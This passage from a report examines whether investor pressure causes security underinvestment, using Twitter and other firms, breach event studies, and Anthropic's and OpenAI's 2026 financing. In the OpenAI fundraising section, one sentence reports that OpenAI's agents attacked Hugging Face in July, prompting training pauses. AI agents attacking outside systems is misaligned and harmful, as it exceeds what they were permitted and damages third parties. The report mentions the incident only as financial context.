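Of the four firms, Twitter faced the clearest pressure from investors. In early 2020, the hedge fund Elliott Management bought a large stake and tried to remove the chief executive, Jack Dorsey. He stayed, but Elliott got a seat on the board. In February 2021, Twitter promised investors that it would roughly double its revenue by 2023. It also promised to double the number of features released per employee, counting only those that directly increased users or revenue. Security work would rarely count towards that target, so engineers had a reason to put it off.

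Peiter Zatko, whom Dorsey hired to run security in November 2020, told federal regulators in a 2022 complaint that the company was badly protected. He said that roughly half the staff could reach live systems and users' data, and that about half of the company's 500,000 servers ran outdated software. He also claimed that executives could earn bonuses of up to $10 million for increasing the number of daily users. Zatko later told the Senate that executives' incentives led them to put profit ahead of security.

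If he is right about the bonuses, there is evidence for most of the steps linking investor pressure to underinvestment in security. An investor demanded growth, the company set targets for it, and executives stood to gain personally from meeting them. The evidence does not identify a particular security upgrade that managers delayed to meet a target.

Twitter replied that it had fired Zatko in January 2022 for ineffective leadership and poor performance, and that his account was inaccurate and lacked context. He had run security for more than a year, so some of the failures he described were partly his responsibility. But he was a respected expert making claims to regulators who could investigate them, so he is less likely to have invented the basic facts.

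But much of Twitter's security weakness predated Elliott's arrival. Hackers broke into Twitter in 2009, and the FTC responded by putting the company under a security order in 2011, two years before it listed. When hackers, including teenagers, took over the accounts of Barack Obama and Joe Biden in July 2020, Twitter had no chief information security officer. New York's financial regulator found that the post had been empty since December 2019, before Elliott's campaign became public. At most, pressure for growth made an already insecure company harder to fix.

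Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, which ended the pressure from the stock market. He put about $13 billion of debt on the company and dismissed about half its staff, and its security, privacy and compliance chiefs resigned within two weeks. The debt and falling advertising revenue gave him urgent reasons to cut costs. A company that replaces its public shareholders with a single owner can therefore still face short-term financial pressure.

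### How closely the AI labs resemble these firms

| Company | Who controlled it | Main pressure | What an intruder could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Many shareholders | Features, with some for profit | Customers' email and documents |
| SolarWinds | Two private-equity firms | Profit | A way into customers' networks |
| Zoom | The founder and early investors | Growth | Users' conversations |
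| Twitter before Musk | Many shareholders | Growth and features | Users' private messages and accounts |
| Anthropic | A company the founders control, and a trust | Features | Model weights, methods and customers' data |

Of the problems in these cases, the way Microsoft reportedly rewarded Azure staff is the most likely to recur at AI labs. A lab can have plenty of money and a good security team, yet promote engineers mainly for improving its models. A larger security budget wouldn't change that, but new promotion rules might. Like Microsoft, a lab could also appoint deputy security chiefs who answer to the head of security and could object when a product team wants to postpone a security fix.

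Founder control gives labs some of the freedom Zoom had when Yuan quickly halted work on new features. Anthropic's founders, for example, have enough votes to survive most shareholders' complaints. But control only helps if the person in control wants more security, and Musk, who dismissed many of Twitter's staff, also controls SpaceX and therefore xAI.

SolarWinds is a poor comparison for the leading labs while investors are still willing to fund growth. Anthropic has plenty of cash, so it doesn't need to save money on password security or security staff. But if its revenue growth slowed, shareholders might start asking for profit, and managers who couldn't cancel its compute contracts would have to cut spending elsewhere, perhaps on security.

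Labs differ from the four older firms mainly in what a thief could take. Intruders at those firms mostly threatened customers and users, so much of the harm fell on them rather than on the firms. A lab has a stronger selfish reason to protect its weights, but less chance of recovering from a theft. Microsoft revoked the stolen login-signing key within days of identifying it, but a lab has no way to disable a stolen copy of its weights.

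## How investors react to breaches and to delays for security

Managers who care about the share price have a reason to spend more on security if the price falls sharply after a breach, and a reason to spend less if it falls when they delay a model to protect it better. For more than 20 years, economists have measured how share prices react to breaches. Evidence about delays is much newer and comes mostly from Anthropic, which disclosed a delay for security shortly before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

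### How an event study works

A company's shares can fall on the day it announces a breach simply because the whole market fell. Economists use an event study to remove the market's effect. They take the months before the announcement and work out how the share usually moves with the market:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α is the share's average daily drift. The formula gives an expected return for each day around the announcement. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return.

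Suppose a share has a β of 1.2 and an α of zero, and the company announces a breach on day 0.

| Day | Market | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| 0 | −1.0% | −1.2% | −2.7% | −1.5% |
| +1 | +1.0% | +1.2% | +1.4% | +0.2% |
| Total | +0.5% | +0.6% | −0.9% | −1.5% |

The share price fell 0.9% over the three days, when it would normally have risen 0.6%, so the announcement seems to have cost shareholders 1.5% of the company's value. For a company worth $100 billion, that is $1.5 billion.

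A single result like this is weak evidence. If the share's abnormal return typically varies by about 2% a day, it will vary by about 3.5% over three days (2% × √3), so a 1.5% fall could easily be chance. Averaging over 165 breaches reduces the chance variation to about 0.27%, so an average fall of 0.8% would be hard to explain by chance.

The method also needs the right date and no other big news at the same time. It measures only how much the news surprised investors. If they already expected a firm to suffer a breach, the share price already reflects that risk and will hardly move.

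### What a breach costs shareholders

In *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (2021), Kamiya, Kang and colleagues studied 307 attacks on 224 listed American firms between 2005 and 2017. In each attack, an outsider broke in and personal information was lost. Some earlier research had found no reaction in share prices, perhaps because it used the wrong dates, so they checked each date by hand against newswires. The table gives the firms' average abnormal returns. The split by type of information covers 165 attacks.

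| Days around the announcement | All attacks | Financial information lost | No financial information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.8% | −1.1% | −0.2% |
| 5 | −1.1% | −1.5% | −0.2% |
| 11 | −1.1% | −1.6% | +0.1% |

The shares hadn't recovered by the end of the 11-day window, which runs from five trading days before the announcement to five after it. When the attackers took no financial information, such as credit card numbers, the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. But there were only 47 such attacks, and the difference between them and the attacks that did take financial information is statistically weak.

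Kamiya and colleagues also followed firms for three years after an attack in which they lost financial information, comparing them with similar firms that hadn't been attacked. The attacked firms' sales growth was about 3.2 percentage points lower, and their credit ratings were three quarters of a notch lower two years after the attack. Their return on assets didn't clearly fall, except among large firms and makers of durable goods.

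The attacked firms' boards also became 19 percentage points more likely to monitor risk across the whole firm, and they cut the share of the chief executive's pay that came from bonuses. In Kamiya and colleagues' theory, a well-informed firm that had chosen its level of risk correctly wouldn't change its policies after an attack, because it would have already allowed for the possibility. The changes therefore suggest that many of these firms had underestimated the danger and might have spent too little on security even by their own standards. However, the boards may just have wanted to look responsible.

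Investors may reward firms for taking care in advance. Shares fell about four percentage points less when the board had already been paying attention to risk. This result is also statistically weak, but such a reward would encourage managers to spend on security.

Across 75 attacks, the study found that shareholders lost $104 billion, and that the firms' direct costs, such as investigations, repairs and legal penalties, explain only about 1% of the loss. That percentage needs more caution. The study counted only attacks followed by a fall in the share price, so the total loss includes falls that happened by chance, with no chance rises to offset them. The calculation also treats direct costs as zero for all but the 21 attacks where information on them was available. For those 21, direct costs still explain only about 7% of the loss, so investors do seem to worry about more than the immediate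 bills.

After a breach, shares in other firms in the same industry also fell, by about 0.4% over three days and 0.9% over eleven, presumably because investors suspected those firms had similar weaknesses. If AI labs are like other firms in this respect, when one lab is careless, its competitors' shareholders bear part of the cost.

These findings are hard to apply to stolen model weights. *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (2018), an earlier version of the same research, found little effect unless the attackers took consumers' financial information, and a thief who copied a lab's weights might take no customer records. Investors could still see the theft as a serious threat to the lab's business, as they did when they sold American technology shares in response to Moonshot's cheap Kimi K3 model. But Kimi K3 was a rival product that anyone could try, whereas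 investors might have nothing to react to for months after a quiet theft.

### Breaches that firms hide or bury

Event studies can include only breaches that become public, and firms have some control over which ones do. When American listed firms disclosed an attack themselves, their shares fell by about 0.7% in the month it became known. When outsiders uncovered an attack that the firm had kept quiet, shares fell by about 3.6%, or by 4.8% if the firm had stayed silent for at least two weeks.

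Managers probably hide the worst attacks, and investors may also punish them for hiding an attack. Either way, an average based on voluntary disclosures understates what breaches cost. A manager who expects to keep a breach secret also has less reason to pay to prevent it. By one estimate, managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is about a 40% chance one has happened.

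Firms that do announce a breach can choose the day. *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* finds that American announcements between 2008 and 2018 tended to fall on days when other business news was predictably heavy. The researchers suspected that the other news distracts investors and reduces the fall in the share price.

Professional analysts don't seem very alarmed by breaches. According to *The Effects of Cybersecurity Breach Disclosures on Analyst Forecast Measures*, they lower their earnings forecasts after a breach but mostly leave their buy or sell recommendations unchanged. This is consistent with analysts treating a breach as a temporary expense, though the researchers suggest that they may also be slow to change recommendations for other reasons.

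Insiders may be able to avoid some of the losses from a breach by selling shares early. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* links a lack of investment in security to a higher risk of breaches, sudden falls in individual firms' share prices, and more profitable share sales by insiders. This resembles Stein's theory, in which managers spend too little on things investors can't see because they can sell some of their shares before the damage shows. But a link between weak security and profitable sales doesn't prove that managers cut security in order to sell.

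### Does pressure for earnings cause breaches?

A fall in the share price after a breach doesn't show whether investor pressure made the breach more likely. Research on websites comes closer to answering that question. The UCLA Anderson Review describes work by Chang, who counted the trackers that listed firms put on their websites to follow visitors. After adjusting for industry and type of site, she found that firms that narrowly beat their annual earnings target had about 20% more trackers than similar firms.

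Firms that used more trackers than usual had about 15% more visits the following month, so tracking could help a firm that was about to miss its target. Investors would see the extra earnings but probably not the loss of visitors' privacy. Trackers are a privacy problem rather than a breach, but each one usually runs another company's code on the site, which gives intruders another way in. Chang's comparison also can't fully separate the effect of pressure from that of managers' character, because managers who push hard to reach their targets may track visitors aggressively all year, whatever analysts expect.

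Kamiya and colleagues' data on which firms suffer attacks give mixed support to the idea that pressure for growth makes firms less secure. Younger firms suffered more attacks in two of four versions of the test, which might mean that recently listed firms are at greater risk. But fast-growing firms and firms short of money suffered slightly fewer. The typical victim was large, well known and highly valued, with much of its value in intangible assets such as software and brands. Leading AI labs fit that description very well, but the pattern probably reflects what attackers want more than which firms neglect security.

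To show that pressure causes breaches, a researcher would need to find pressure that changed for reasons unrelated to security. For instance, when two brokerage firms merge, a company can lose one of the analysts who followed it, regardless of its prospects. If such companies then had fewer breaches than others, analysts' expectations might have contributed to breaches. To study the effect of going public, a researcher could compare companies that listed with companies that planned to but gave up because the market fell. This comparison would still be flawed because listed companies must disclose material breaches, so the number of known breaches could rise after a listing even if the actual number hadn't changed.

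### Anthropic's delay and its share sale

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 disclosed that the company had delayed pre-training a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against model theft. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, NDTV reported. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) adds a warning that the directors' duties to people other than shareholders might lower the value of the shares.

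Investors bought Anthropic's shares anyway and paid more than the company had first estimated. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. A day later the company set the price at $83. It sold 980 million shares for a record $81.3 billion, according to the Hindustan Times, and trading opened on 19 November at $111.50.

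So a lab can disclose a delay for security and still sell its shares on excellent terms. Whether the delay helped or hurt the price is unclear, because nobody knows what investors would have paid without it. If they would have paid $85 a share, the delay cost Anthropic about $1.9 billion on its 956 million new shares, even though the sale broke the record.

The first-day jump isn't a reward for security either. Investors had known about the delay for more than three weeks by then, and new shares often rise when trading begins because the banks that sell them tend to set the price low enough to be sure of finding buyers.

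Anthropic's growth explains most of its high valuation. The company's valuation rose roughly fourfold, from $380 billion in February to about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Its quarterly revenue grew about 3.6 times, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $16.8 billion in the third. Investors could have paid a price like this even if they were indifferent to the delay or mildly annoyed by it.

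Other news in the weeks before the sale would have hidden any reaction to the delay. Mowshowitz says prediction markets lowered Anthropic's expected value by about 4% when its third-quarter revenue came out, around the time of the prospectus. By early November, some investors valued the planned listing at about $1.5 trillion, down from earlier expectations of roughly $2 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). OpenAI's expected value was falling too, so investors had probably become more cautious about AI companies in general, which could be mistaken for a reaction to Anthropic's delay.

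The delay also didn't deprive Anthropic of a demonstration. Investors couldn't have seen the delayed model for months anyway, and on 9 November, ten days before trading began, the company announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Cancelling a launch just before a listing would test investors' patience much more.

### How much control protects the founders

Buyers knew they couldn't outvote the founders over future delays, because Anthropic had reserved 50.1% of the votes on most matters for the founders' company. But they could pay less for the shares. A low price would hurt Anthropic because it pays staff partly in shares and may need to sell more shares to cover its large computing bills.

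The sale was fairly small, at about 5% of the company's value. In the earlier example of Stein's formula, managers who sell a tenth of their shares turn down hidden investments that return less than 83%. If they sell a twentieth, the threshold falls to about 45%. The figures are invented, and 45% is still far above the 10% that shareholders would accept. But a lab that sells a small stake should feel less pressure than one that sells a large one.

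On the first day of trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said. Anthropic had already set the offer price, so the promise can't have affected what buyers paid in the offering. The promise covers the pace of training and release rather than any particular level of security. But the sale made it easier to keep, because Anthropic received about $79.4 billion on top of the $131 billion it already held and shouldn't have to ask investors for more money soon.

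### The delay announced after the listing

On 30 November, eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes him as wanting time to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". He said no incident had prompted the decision.

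Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees, including some senior team leaders, to alignment, security and related work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that he also said he would extend the delay if progress by January was too slow, and that Anthropic has postponed the general release of some advanced models.

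This may be the same delay the prospectus mentioned, since "at least six weeks" is also "more than a month". If so, investors knew about the delay before they bought, and they learned from the essay only when training would start and how many people were moving. If it is a separate delay, Anthropic has held back training twice for security. Either way, buyers could already read in the prospectus that Anthropic had delayed training for security, which weakens the cynical view that the company saved the details until it had the money. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus in October as a sign that Anthropic wouldn't slow down alone.

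The share price moved a lot around the announcement. *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (finanzen.at, 2026) gives the prices up to 30 November, and the German article *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) gives the later ones.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | News |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 at the close | First day of trading |
| 25 November | Fell to $73.85 | |
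| 30 November | $106.45 at the close | Amodei announces the delay |
| 2 December | $111.78 at the close | |
| 3 December | $121.04 at the close | |
| 4 December, overnight | $117.12 | Anthropic to join the Nasdaq 100 index; OpenAI reported to have missed its revenue target |

Anthropic's shares gained 5% in the two days after 30 November and 14% in three. There was clearly no sell-off, but the gains don't show that investors liked the delay. The shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, far too few to estimate how they normally move. They had also just risen 44% from their low of 25 November, so a reaction of a few percent would be impossible to detect.

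There were many other reasons for the price to move. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reported that the shares slipped on the second day as the listing failed to revive enthusiasm for AI companies. Three days later, Moadel's *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (2026) reported that they were falling while shares in AI infrastructure companies surged. Moadel suggested that the company's governance and the supply of its shares might be to blame. If investors pay less for the shares because the founders control the company, the discount may reflect Amodei's freedom to delay a model. But investors could dislike founder control for many reasons unrelated to security.

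Funds that track the Nasdaq 100 must buy Anthropic's shares regardless of its security, because the company joins the index on 21 December. JPMorgan expects this to create more than $12 billion of demand.

### A penalty too small to measure

Investors could discourage security work without anyone being able to detect it. Suppose an upgrade would cut a lab's chance of a public breach this year by five percentage points, and a breach would lower the lab's value by 0.8%, the average three-day fall in Kamiya and colleagues' study. To shareholders, the upgrade would then be worth 0.04% of the lab's value, or $600 million for a lab worth $1.5 trillion.

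If the upgrade also delayed a model, and investors valued the lab 0.1% lower because of the delay, shareholders would lose $1.5 billion. Managers who watched only the share price would cancel the upgrade. But nobody could detect a 0.1% fall in a share price that moves by several percent in a day. The rise in Anthropic's shares after its announcement therefore doesn't rule out a penalty large enough to change managers' decisions.

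If investors instead expect a theft of weights to destroy a tenth of the lab's value, as in the earlier example, the same upgrade would be worth $7.5 billion and would easily justify the delay. The result depends largely on whether investors would treat stolen weights like an ordinary data breach or like the loss of the lab's main product.

### OpenAI's fundraising after the attack

OpenAI offers a rough comparison, because its security failure was public when it next sought funding. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it then paused some of its training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding* (2026) reports that by the end of September OpenAI had pushed back its listing and was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn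 bridge round* (Dina, 2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman as wanting to "get our feet under us" before listing.

OpenAI had received about $11 billion by 6 November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and expected to raise at most $20 billion in the whole round, which was less than it wanted, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*. The newspaper attributes the smaller round to a fall in AI shares, worries about spending on data centres, and the risk of new obstacles to building them after the American midterm elections.

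The attack and the pauses may have lowered OpenAI's valuation slightly, but they didn't deter investors, who still valued the company 47% more highly than in March. The attack was already well known when OpenAI sought a $1.4 trillion valuation, so it can't easily explain why that figure fell over the next five weeks.

Private valuations are also a crude measure of what investors think. A company negotiates one every few months, and investors sometimes accept a high figure in exchange for special terms, such as the right to get their money back first. Outsiders also disagreed about OpenAI's revenue. Dina's article put it at nearly $70 billion a year, while a Wall Street Journal report in December put it at about $50 billion and said it had hardly grown in two months. The investors who joined the round may have seen better figures, but outsiders can't tell how those investors arrived at $1.25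 trillion.
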